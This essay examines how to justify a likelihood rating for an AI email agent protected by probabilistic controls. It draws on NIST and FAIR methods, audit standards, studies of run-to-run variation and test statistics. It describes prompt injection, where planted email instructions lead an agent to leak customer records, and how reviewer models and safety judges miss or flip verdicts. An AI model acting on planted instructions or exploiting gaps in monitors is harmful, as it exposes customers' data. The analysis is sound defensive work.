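# Residual risk of AI agents with probabilistic controls: what evidence can justify a likelihood rating

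## What a residual-risk rating states and what it assumes about controls

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place. Organisations usually state it as a likelihood and an impact. Likelihood is the probability that a named harmful event happens at least once in a stated period of use, and impact is the harm done if it happens. A manager uses a rating such as "likelihood low, impact moderate" to decide whether to accept the risk or pay for more controls. For ordinary software, much of the evidence behind the likelihood comes from checking that the controls exist and work. In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or code. That evidence is harder to obtain for agents, because an agent and many of the controls around it can behave differently each time they receive the same input.

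### Terms and a running example

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30. NIST treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and controls as managerial, operational or technical safeguards or countermeasures. The guide's glossary has no entry for inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for controls. Auditors do use the term, and ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), a Singapore auditing standard, requires them to assess inherent risk separately from control risk, the risk that a company's controls fail to prevent or catch an error. The separation matters because a low residual rating can mean that the event was never likely, or that it was likely but the controls nearly always stop it. In the second case, the rating depends on the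 strength of the evidence about the controls.

One example is an AI agent that reads a company's incoming email and documents, looks up customer records and sends mail. It handles 10,000 tasks a month, or 120,000 a year. The harmful event is customer records reaching an unauthorised recipient. The agent can cause this by mistake, for instance by attaching the wrong customer's file. It can also happen through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre regards prompt injection as a risk that remains after mitigation.

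Three controls stand in the way:

- A classifier screens incoming text for planted instructions.
- A second model reviews outgoing messages before they leave.
- A list of permitted recipients blocks mail to any address that is not on it.

The list is a deterministic control because it always gives the same result for the same input. The classifier and the reviewing model are probabilistic controls, which stop harmful actions only some of the time. A control's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through.

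The set-up is ordinary, and security agencies already warn about parts of it. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts describes attackers putting malicious prompts in phishing emails to target agents that monitor a mailbox. The agencies also warn that allow lists can be incomplete or out of date, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant with access to customer records probably goes beyond that advice, which is one reason its owner would need a defensible statement of the risk.

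### How NIST's scale produces a rating

Under SP 800-30, an assessor rates how likely the event is to begin, then how likely it is to cause harm once it has begun, and combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood. All three ratings use the same five levels, each with a range on a scale from 0 to 100. For errors and accidents, but not attacks, NIST also gives a yearly frequency for each level. The last column of the table below converts that frequency into a rate per task for the assistant.

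| Likelihood | Score | Frequency of errors and accidents | Equivalent at 120,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | More than 100 times a year | More than 1 task in 1,200 |
| High | 80–95 | 10 to 100 times a year | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,200 |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 1 to 10 times a year | 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 12,000 |
| Low | 5–20 | Less than once a year, more than once in 10 years | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 120,000 |
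| Very low | 0–4 | Less than once in 10 years | Less than 1 in 1.2 million |

In the prompt-injection route, an assessor might be almost certain that somebody will email the assistant planted instructions within the year, and so rate initiation very high. If the assessor also believes the controls make harm from such an email unlikely, and rates that step low, NIST's sample matrix gives an overall likelihood of moderate. If the impact is also moderate, which in NIST's terms means a serious adverse effect such as significant financial loss, a further matrix gives a moderate risk. If the assessor had more confidence in the controls and rated the chance of harm very low, the overall likelihood and the risk would both be low.

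NIST also lets organisations choose how to combine the two ratings: they can take the higher, the lower or a weighted average, provided they make the rule explicit. In the case just described, taking the higher gives very high, taking the lower gives low, and an equally weighted average gives moderate.

The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* makes the more basic objection that a loss cannot be likelier than the attack that causes it. NIST's matrix allows this, because an attack with a low likelihood (5 to 20 on the scale) and a very high chance of harm gets an overall likelihood of moderate, which starts at 21. NIST explains in a footnote that its "likelihood" is not strictly a likelihood but a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement. *Fixing NIST 800-30* replies that a scale from 0 to 100 encourages people to read the score as a probability, and that calling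 it a score does not justify ranking the loss above the attack. I think the objection holds for anyone who must decide whether to accept a risk, since they cannot work out from a score of 50 how many disclosures to expect.

The frequency column is more useful, but it does not match the scores. An event that occurs at a steady average rate of once every two years has about a 39% chance of happening at least once in a given year. Its likelihood is low by frequency but moderate if the score is read as a percentage. An assessor rating likelihood for the assistant should therefore state which column they used. They should also give the expected number of events, because NIST's risk matrix assigns the same moderate risk to a moderate-impact event whether it happens twice a year or two hundred times. NIST recognises this problem and suggests that organisations define the accumulated harm from repeated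 events as a separate event.

The scale describes controls only in words. NIST reserves the lowest vulnerability severity for a weakness whose control is "fully implemented, assessed, and effective", and uses phrases such as "somewhat effective" for higher levels. Assessors have nowhere on the scale to record that the reviewer of outgoing messages misses 3% of harmful ones, or how many tests produced that figure.

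### Frequency times loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) defines risk numerically, as the frequency of loss events multiplied by the size of the loss. The frequency of loss events is the frequency of threat events multiplied by vulnerability, which in FAIR means the share of threat events that end in a loss. Suppose the assistant receives 240 emails a year with planted instructions, and one in 200 leads to a disclosure. The company should then expect 1.2 disclosures a year. At $20,000 each, the expected annual loss is $24,000. If one in 2,000 succeeds, the expected loss falls to $2,400. Since vulnerability cannot exceed 1, the calculated frequency of successful attacks can never exceed the frequency of attacks, so the objection to NIST's matrix does not apply to FAIR.

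The arithmetic is sound, but someone has to supply the vulnerability figure. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* describes an agent that scans 500 vendors a day and emails them about security problems. It assumes that 0.5% of scans end in a malformed legal message and counts 2.5 such messages a week, but the product is 2.5 a day. The post puts the untreated loss at $6 million to $12 million a year, with a direct cost of $50,000 to $250,000 per incident. At the corrected rate, even $50,000 per incident comes to about $45 million a year if the agent runs every day.

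The same example's treatment of controls is weaker. Human approval of each email and a reset of the agent's context supposedly cut the expected loss from $12 million to less than $50,000, a factor of more than 240. The FAIR Institute reports no test of either control. The dollar figure depends on its assertion that human approval brings vulnerability "to near zero", but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a measurement.

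The post cites a rule of thumb from Meta that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The assistant in the running example has all three. For such an agent, with no human approval or other validation, the FAIR Institute puts vulnerability to targeted prompt injection close to 1.0. Both NIST's method and FAIR leave the assessor to find evidence of how far the classifier, the reviewer and the recipient list lower that number.

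### Why auditors test an automated control so little

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much to test a control before relying on it, and they treat manual and automated controls differently. *Auditing Standard No. 12*, from the US regulator of listed-company audits (the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB), calls for tests of how consistently staff apply manual controls when an auditor plans to rely on them. A person may check 50 invoices properly and approve the next without checking it. Information technology, by contrast, lets an organisation "consistently apply predefined business rules", according to the AUASB (2021), Australia's auditing standards board.

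PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, allows a practice called benchmarking because of this difference. The PCAOB reasons that entirely automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure. Once an auditor has tested such a control to establish a baseline, the auditor may conclude in a later year that it still works without repeating the tests. This is allowed only if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, the auditor continues to test them, and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline. The auditor must also re-establish the baseline after a time. AS 2201 does not set the number of tests at one, but the common practice of testing an automated control once, or once for each type of transaction, rests on the same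 reasoning.

This reasoning works for the controls it was meant for. Suppose an accounting system is programmed to reject any invoice without a matching purchase order, and an auditor submits one unmatched invoice and sees it rejected. The system will reject the same invoice tomorrow, and because the rule is simple and known, the auditor can infer from this one test that it will reject other unmatched invoices too.

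The assistant's recipient list belongs with such controls. If the list blocks an outside address in a test, it will keep blocking that address as long as the code and the list stay the same. The test shows less about whether the list is right. AS 2201 notes that an automated control may depend on related tables and data, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. Similarly, the recipient list may still include a former supplier's address. It also includes customers' addresses, because the assistant has to write to them, so it will never stop the assistant from sending one customer's records to another.

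One test is enough to check the invoice rule but not the reviewing model. A language model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the reviewer may block a message in one run and pass the same message in the next. Researchers have measured this variation. If one reviewer misses 1% of harmful messages and another misses 30%, the first will block a single harmful test message 99% of the time and the second 70% of the time. A tester who began with even odds on which reviewer was installed, and saw it block one such message, should now put the chance that it is the better one at about 59%.

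Engineers can fix a model's settings so that identical input gives identical output, and many classifiers already behave this way. A test can then be repeated exactly, but its result still doesn't cover a whole class of inputs, because nobody can write down the rule that the classifier applies. A test on one planted instruction is evidence about that wording and only weak evidence about the next attacker's wording. The miss rate is the share of all the harmful texts the classifier will meet that it fails to catch, so a perfectly repeatable classifier can still have a miss rate of 30%.

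The condition that the control has not changed is also hard to meet. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software whose vendor does not allow access to the source code, because the chance of a program change is remote. But when a company rents a model over the internet, the vendor can change the model even though the company cannot. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from the committee of accounting bodies behind a widely used internal-control framework, warns that vendor updates can erode a system's reliability. It also says that settings such as prompts, thresholds and data connections need the same rigour as other system controls. A changed prompt can alter the reviewer's miss rate even if the model stays the same.

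COSO contrasts generative AI with the rule-based bots covered in its earlier guidance and advises organisations to treat generative AI's outputs as claims that need validation. It also suggests using AI models to cross-check one another. The assistant's outgoing reviewer is a cross-check of this kind, and its verdicts also need validation. The audit firm Deloitte reads the guidance as a move from assurance at one point in time to continuing monitoring. The IAASB (2026), which sets international auditing standards, has proposed revisions to those on audit evidence and on auditors' responses to assessed risks, and is taking comments until 15 December 2026.

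For now, the closest precedent in auditing for a model that reviews messages is a human who reviews them. AS 2201 allows auditors to call a control effective even if it sometimes deviates, and to judge the severity of a weakness without putting a percentage on it. That may be enough for an opinion on a company's accounts, but a likelihood rating for 120,000 tasks a year needs the percentage.

### Randomness in outcomes and ignorance of the rate

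A team that knew the agent's exact failure rate still could not predict which tasks would fail. Statisticians call this randomness aleatory uncertainty. Usually the team does not know the rate either, because it has run few tests or has tested under conditions unlike those of actual use. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. More testing reduces it, but the team can reduce the randomness only by changing the agent or its controls.

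A failure rate and the uncertainty about it are easy to confuse because a likelihood rating combines them. Suppose operator A knows from long experience that its assistant discloses records in one in 1.2 million tasks, or 0.1 times a year. Operator B has a new assistant. B is 90% confident that the failure rate is practically zero, but sees a 10% chance that a flaw in the controls makes it one in 120,000 tasks, or once a year. B's expected number of disclosures is also 0.1 a year, so both assistants are on the boundary between low and very low on NIST's frequency scale.

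Over ten years at constant rates, A would average about one disclosure. B will most likely have none, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its rate is high enough to produce about ten. Randomness partly averages out over many tasks, but a mistaken belief about the rate does not, because it applies to every task.

NIST's discussion of uncertainty is mostly about ignorance. It lists limits on how far the future will resemble the past, incomplete knowledge of attackers, undiscovered vulnerabilities and unrecognised dependencies, and it suggests that assessors report ranges instead of single values. A range would distinguish the two operators, whereas a level does not. A could report 0.1 disclosures a year, while B would have to report a range from zero to one. They should also respond differently to a first disclosure. A should barely change its estimate of the rate, but B should conclude that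 the flaw is real and expect another disclosure within about a year unless it fixes the controls.

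## Repeated runs: how much agents vary on the same input

A team can observe an agent's randomness directly by giving it the same task several times and comparing the results. Researchers have done this with agents, models that refuse harmful requests and models that judge text. Some classifiers gave the same answer every time, while one agent's score moved between pass, partial and fail on almost half its tasks. A team learns little from testing such an agent once. But repeated runs don't provide a likelihood either, and most of the difficulty of rating the email assistant would remain even if it behaved identically on every run.

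### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and randomly draws one token according to them. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i/T), where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be drawn.

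*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next actions. At temperature 1, it looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates the case 20%, asks for clarification 14% and denies the request 2%. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a denial falls to about 0.1%. An agent reads its own output and the results of its actions before it takes the next step, so one different token can change the rest of the run.

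At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, yet the same prompt often produces different text. This happens because computers round after each addition when calculating the scores, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 returns 0, but doing the subtraction first returns 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains how the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on who else is using the service. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the software picks.

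Horace He identified this as the main cause in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the post's explanation that server load, and with it batch size, varies from moment to moment. This affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. The usual explanation had been that a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

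Responses to the same input vary by a non-negligible amount, even at temperature zero. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reran 700 prompts across seven defences at temperature zero and got a different response 6.3% of the time. Longer outputs diverge more. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same four models twice at temperature zero, and only 11 to 32 of 200 responses to reasoning problems matched exactly. In its safety test, the four models gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses out of 200 in one run, and their ranking changed in the other.

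Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines published arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on the batch. A prompt that had produced 80 different completions at temperature zero under standard serving produced only one with these routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% after adding them to SGLang, a program for serving models, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines' original post. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the guarantee holds only while the model, serving software and device stay the same, and real deployments often mix several kinds of each. A company that rents its model over the internet usually cannot control how it is served.

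Even with a perfectly repeatable model, an agent can behave differently between runs because its surroundings change. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory, live databases, web pages, time-outs and the clock as sources of change. For example, the email assistant might find a customer record that a colleague edited a minute ago. Its input has then technically changed, but the person who sent the task sees no difference.

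Small differences in wording can also change verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that check text against a written safety policy. Rewording the policy changed the pass/fail result for 2.9% to 7.4% of items. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, reversed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

### How often outcomes change

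In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so sampling explains little of the variation in those models. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task has a consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks.

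For a task passed four times in five, p is 0.8 and the consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. Five passes would give 1, so a single failure lowers the score by almost two-thirds. Three passes would give 0.04. A task that the agent fails all five times also scores 1, so an email assistant that sent records to the wrong customer on every run would be rated perfectly consistent. The formula also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs, although the formula gives zero when p is exactly 0.5.

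Consistency was low for every model, and the newest models were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. Rabanser and colleagues also tested each task with five paraphrased versions of its instructions. The agents generally handled tool failures and data format changes well, but many were sensitive to the paraphrasing.

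A simpler measure is the share of tasks whose result changes category between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, five times each under five agent configurations. The share of tasks that moved between pass, partial and fail ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The grading code did not cause these changes, because it returned the same verdict whenever it was rerun on the same saved output. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks, between 27% and 42% of tasks changed category.

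The 46% is uncertain. Sonnet varied on 23 of the 50 tasks, but in an earlier campaign with the same configuration it had varied on only 22 of 87 tasks, which included those 50. Sediqin and colleagues report both results and describe the verdict from five runs as a sample. Such differences should be expected with so few runs, because an agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs and looking stable.

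*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a GPT-5 agent that attempted each desktop task in the OSWorld benchmark ten times. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times.

They then tried to remove the model's randomness from three smaller agents by setting the temperature to zero and using batch-independent arithmetic. The chance of succeeding three times in a row rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for an agent built on Qwen. OpenCUA's results still varied between runs. It succeeded in 25.9% of single runs, and its chance of three successes would also have been 25.9% if repeated runs of a task had always had the same outcome. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop environment. Purely cosmetic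 changes to that environment lowered a Claude agent's chance of three successes from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Clearer instructions helped more than repeatability did. Rewriting them to spell out what counted as success raised the GPT-5 agent's chance of three successes from 45.4% to 57.6%. However, the rewriting used the benchmark's grading scripts, which a real user would not have.

These experiments measure whether agents finish their work. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted in December 2025) comes closer to security by measuring whether models refuse harmful requests. Larsen gave 876 such requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five labels were not all the same.

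| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Some of these flips come from the labelling model. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 returned five identical texts for each of 154 requests, but the labelling model still gave mixed labels for nine of them. The number of flips also depends on how refusals are defined. Across all temperatures together, 24.9% of requests had at least one change of label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. In the Llama model, 89% of copyright-related requests fell below Larsen's stability threshold, while none of the self-harm requests did.

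The most relevant figures for the assistant's controls come from moderation. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reran unchanged cases two more times on each system. General-purpose language models acting as judges reversed 4.0% to 8.6% of their decisions. Jev, a specialised decision model, reversed 1% on one task and none on another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found similar stability on a different set of 50 questions. Four of five decision models repeated every answer, and the fifth repeated 96%. The assistant's incoming classifier is therefore probably more consistent than the language model that reviews its outgoing mail.

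### What these experiments leave out

None of the four main studies tested an agent together with the security controls around it. Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks from their scope. They used a language model to check for broken rules on τ-bench and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. That resembles the assistant attaching the wrong customer's file, but it isn't evidence about prompt injection. Larsen used direct requests instead of disguised ones, and the models had no tools. A model refusing to answer is also different from a reviewer blocking an email.

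Testers also can't infer a control's miss rate from how often it reverses its decisions. Suppose a reviewer has a 3% chance of missing any harmful message. Two runs on the same harmful message will then disagree 5.8% of the time. A reviewer that always misses 20% of harmful messages, decides another 11.6% by coin toss and always catches the rest would have the same disagreement rate, but it would miss about 26% of harmful messages. Repeated runs alone can't distinguish these cases, because messages that the reviewer always misses never produce a disagreement. To measure the miss rate, testers need to know which messages are harmful and count how many get through.

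Repeated runs are even less likely to reveal rare failures. Suppose the assistant discloses records in one task in 12,000. That is ten times a year, the boundary between moderate and high on NIST's frequency scale. Only about one in 2,400 five-run tests would include a disclosure. Even 825 runs, enough to go through GAIA five times, would include at least one only about 7% of the time. If five runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

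### Whether randomness is the obstacle

A random process is easy to rate when its rate is known, as it was for operator A in the earlier example. The large variation between runs therefore doesn't by itself explain why it is hard to put a likelihood on an agent's failures.

An overall score can also stay steady while individual results change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged comparison of two models and found that 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because random changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Replacing the judge moved the score by up to four points, which rerunning the old judge would not have revealed. The 21.2% figure is probably high because the two models were almost evenly matched.

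Even entirely deterministic software can have a probability of failure, because its inputs vary. Rabanser and colleagues recount the classical definition of reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A billing program that mishandles every invoice dated 29 February does so identically each time, and the chance of an error depends on which invoices arrive. Engineers call the mix of demands on a system its operational profile. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, in aircraft whose flight software must behave deterministically.

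Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents, because agents lack an agreed meaning of failure, a fixed distribution of demands and specified operating conditions. They mention randomness only under operating conditions, alongside drift in software, data and user behaviour.

The gaps are narrower for the email assistant. The failure is clear enough, since customer records either reach an unauthorised recipient or do not. The company can also sample ordinary emails from its archive and record the model, temperature and permissions it tested. But it cannot sample the messages attackers will write next year or know how the vendor will change the model, and both problems would remain even if the assistant always gave the same output for the same input.

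Repeatability can make testing less informative. Suppose two reviewers each miss 3% of harmful messages. One is random and has a 3% chance of missing any given message. The other is fixed and always misses the same 3% and catches the rest. If 400 unrelated harmful messages arrive in a year, the company should expect 12 misses from either reviewer. Sending one harmful message to the random reviewer 400 times would give a fair estimate of its miss rate. The fixed reviewer would either block that message every time or miss it every time, so the tester would learn no more than from a single run. Estimating the fixed reviewer's miss rate requires many different harmful messages.

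If a tester runs each of m tasks k times, the standard formula for the variance of the estimated average score is B/m + W/(mk), where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. Increasing k reduces only the second term. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sediqin and colleagues estimated B at 0.143 and W at 0.040. With scores from 0 to 1, running 50 tasks once each would give a standard error of about 0.060. Running each task five times would reduce it to 0.055, whereas using the same 250 runs on 250 different tasks would reduce it to 0.027.

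Making the assistant repeatable would not necessarily make it safer. In the baseline moderation test of *Same Attack, Different Judge*, before any attack, Jev, a very stable judge, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the less stable ones, each missed 21 of 100 harmful requests. Larsen's models complied with the fewest requests at temperature 1.0, the setting with the most flips, though Larsen cautions that this may be because their answers became less coherent. A repeatable assistant would fail on the same emails every time, but its owner still would not know how many of next year's emails it would fail on.

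### What randomness adds

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Rabanser and other Princeton researchers, says that targeted mitigation is possible when an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, but not when it fails on different tasks each time. If the assistant always mishandled scanned attachments, the company could send those to a person, though it would first have to discover the pattern. This is a sound reason to prefer repeatable agents, but it has more to do with lowering the risk than estimating it.

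Randomness also weakens any comparison between two tests. Suppose a planted instruction gets past the reviewer in 5% of runs. An engineer rewrites the reviewer's prompt, tries the same instruction 20 times and sees no failure. Even if the rewrite changed nothing, 20 clean runs would occur 36% of the time, and the engineer would need 59 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%. With a repeatable reviewer, one run would show whether that wording still gets through. *Same Attack, Different Judge* makes a similar point about attack tests, noting that an attack success rate of 5% means nothing if the judge reverses 8% of its decisions without any attack.

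After an incident, replaying the email may not reproduce the disclosure, so the company needs records of what the assistant read and did. An attacker whose message fails can also send it again unchanged, hoping for a different result.

More runs and better logs can deal with most of these difficulties. They help much less with unfamiliar inputs and attackers, because repeating old messages reveals little about new ones. Results from one version also may not carry over to the next. In small samples, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 varied less between runs than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam. A team testing the assistant on a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on different messages like those it expects to receive, and keep repeated runs for checking fixes and for messages that have already nearly caused a disclosure.

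## Statistical theory: what a series of tests without failure supports

Suppose the team runs the assistant on 300 different emails, drawn at random from the kind it will handle, and no customer record reaches an unauthorised recipient. This is a clean test series, meaning the testers observed no failure. It supports an upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, because an assistant that discloses records in one of every 200 tasks on average would still get through 300 runs without a disclosure 22% of the time.

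### The bound after n clean runs

If each run fails with probability p, and the result of one run has no bearing on the next, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this chance. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which it has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than a few dozen runs the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

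For 300 clean runs, the bound is 0.99%. At 10,000 tasks a month, that failure rate would mean about 100 disclosures a month, or 1,200 a year, which is "very high" on NIST's frequency scale. The 300 runs therefore cannot rule out any of NIST's five levels. About 30,000 clean runs are needed to support a claim that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, and even that rate allows about one disclosure a month. The table applies the same calculation to the boundaries of NIST's scale.

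| Claim about the average frequency | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean runs needed | Equivalent period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 a year (high or below) | 1 in 1,200 | 3,600 | 11 days |
| At most 10 a year (moderate or below) | 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 | 3.6 months |
| At most 1 a year (low or below) | 1 in 120,000 | 360,000 | 3 years |
| At most 1 in 10 years (very low) | 1 in 1.2 million | 3.6 million | 30 years |

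To claim an average of at most one disclosure per period, the team has to test about three periods' worth of tasks without seeing any disclosures, as the last column shows.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a series this long without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). It is not the chance that the true rate lies below the bound, although it is easily misread that way. If every assistant on the market failed on 2% of tasks, about one in 430 would still pass 300 runs without a failure, and each of those would have a failure rate twice the bound. To say how probable it is that a particular assistant meets the bound, the team also needs some idea, before testing, of how failure rates vary among assistants.

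### When a test does fail

A series with some failures still supports a bound. The standard method, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, asks the same question as before: how high could the failure rate be before a result this good became a 5% event? If k of n runs fail, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

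Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. With k = 0, the sum has one term and the formula reduces to the bound for a series without failure. One failure in 300 runs gives a bound of about 1.6%, and three failures give about 2.6%, although the observed rate is then only 1%. To claim a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

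Statistical software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. After 300 runs without failure, the upper end of that interval is 1.22%, while the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.99%. Either figure is defensible, but the report should label it as one-sided or two-sided.

The team has to choose the number of runs before it starts. If it plans 300 runs but extends the series to 473 whenever it sees one failure, an assistant with a 1% failure rate will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Testing many versions increases the risk of a false pass even more. If an engineer tests 20 versions of a prompt, each of which fails on 1% of tasks, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces 300 clean runs. The engineer should then test the chosen version again on new emails.

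More often, an engineer will find the cause of a failure, change the prompt and rerun the email that went wrong. The 299 earlier successes and the successful rerun do not add up to 300 clean runs, because they come from two different systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault and make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the changed software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. For the assistant, the cautious practice is to restart the count after every change to a model, prompt or threshold.

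### How far testing alone can go

Engineers of safety-critical software worked out these limits decades ago, and the usual references are still two papers from 1993. Both address the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, starts from the same formula for n clean runs. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

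Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour needs 31.7 years of testing to reach the same standard, while one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. This case matters more for the assistant, which handles about 14 tasks an hour and whose owner is worried about one disclosure a year rather than one in a hundred thousand years. If a run takes a minute and costs ten cents, 100 copies of the assistant could complete 3.6 million runs in 25 days for $360,000. The 30,000 runs needed to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take the same 100 copies five hours and cost $3,000.

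A lack of computing power thus doesn't stop the owner of an ordinary business agent from supporting a low rating. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts had therefore moved to the test equipment and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. They also explained that what a team can show depends on the system and the available evidence, so they had not set the fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that other writers often cited them for.

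Their 1993 paper calculates how likely a program is to keep working after a period without failure. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate treats all rates as equally likely, then sees the program run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. By the same formula, an assistant with 300 clean runs has an even chance of a disclosure in its next 300 tasks, which is less than a day's work, and only a 3% chance of getting through its first month without one.

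Few owners would accept the second figure, and reasonably so. An observer who treats all failure rates as equally likely puts only a 1% chance on the rate being below 1%, which is far too pessimistic about an assistant built with some care. But an owner who rejects the figure is relying on something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a feasible test provides so little information that strong confidence afterwards requires strong belief beforehand. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

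Finding and fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the limit. In the command-and-control system whose failure records Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing time had to grow almost twelvefold for the average time between failures to rise less than fourfold. The faults that appear most often are fixed first, so each later fix removes less risk.

### How much prior belief changes the answer

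In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses their belief before testing as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. Nobody can honestly specify a whole distribution, so the assessor makes up some of its details for convenience. After a series of tests without failure, those details can determine the answer, because the data contain no failures to correct them.

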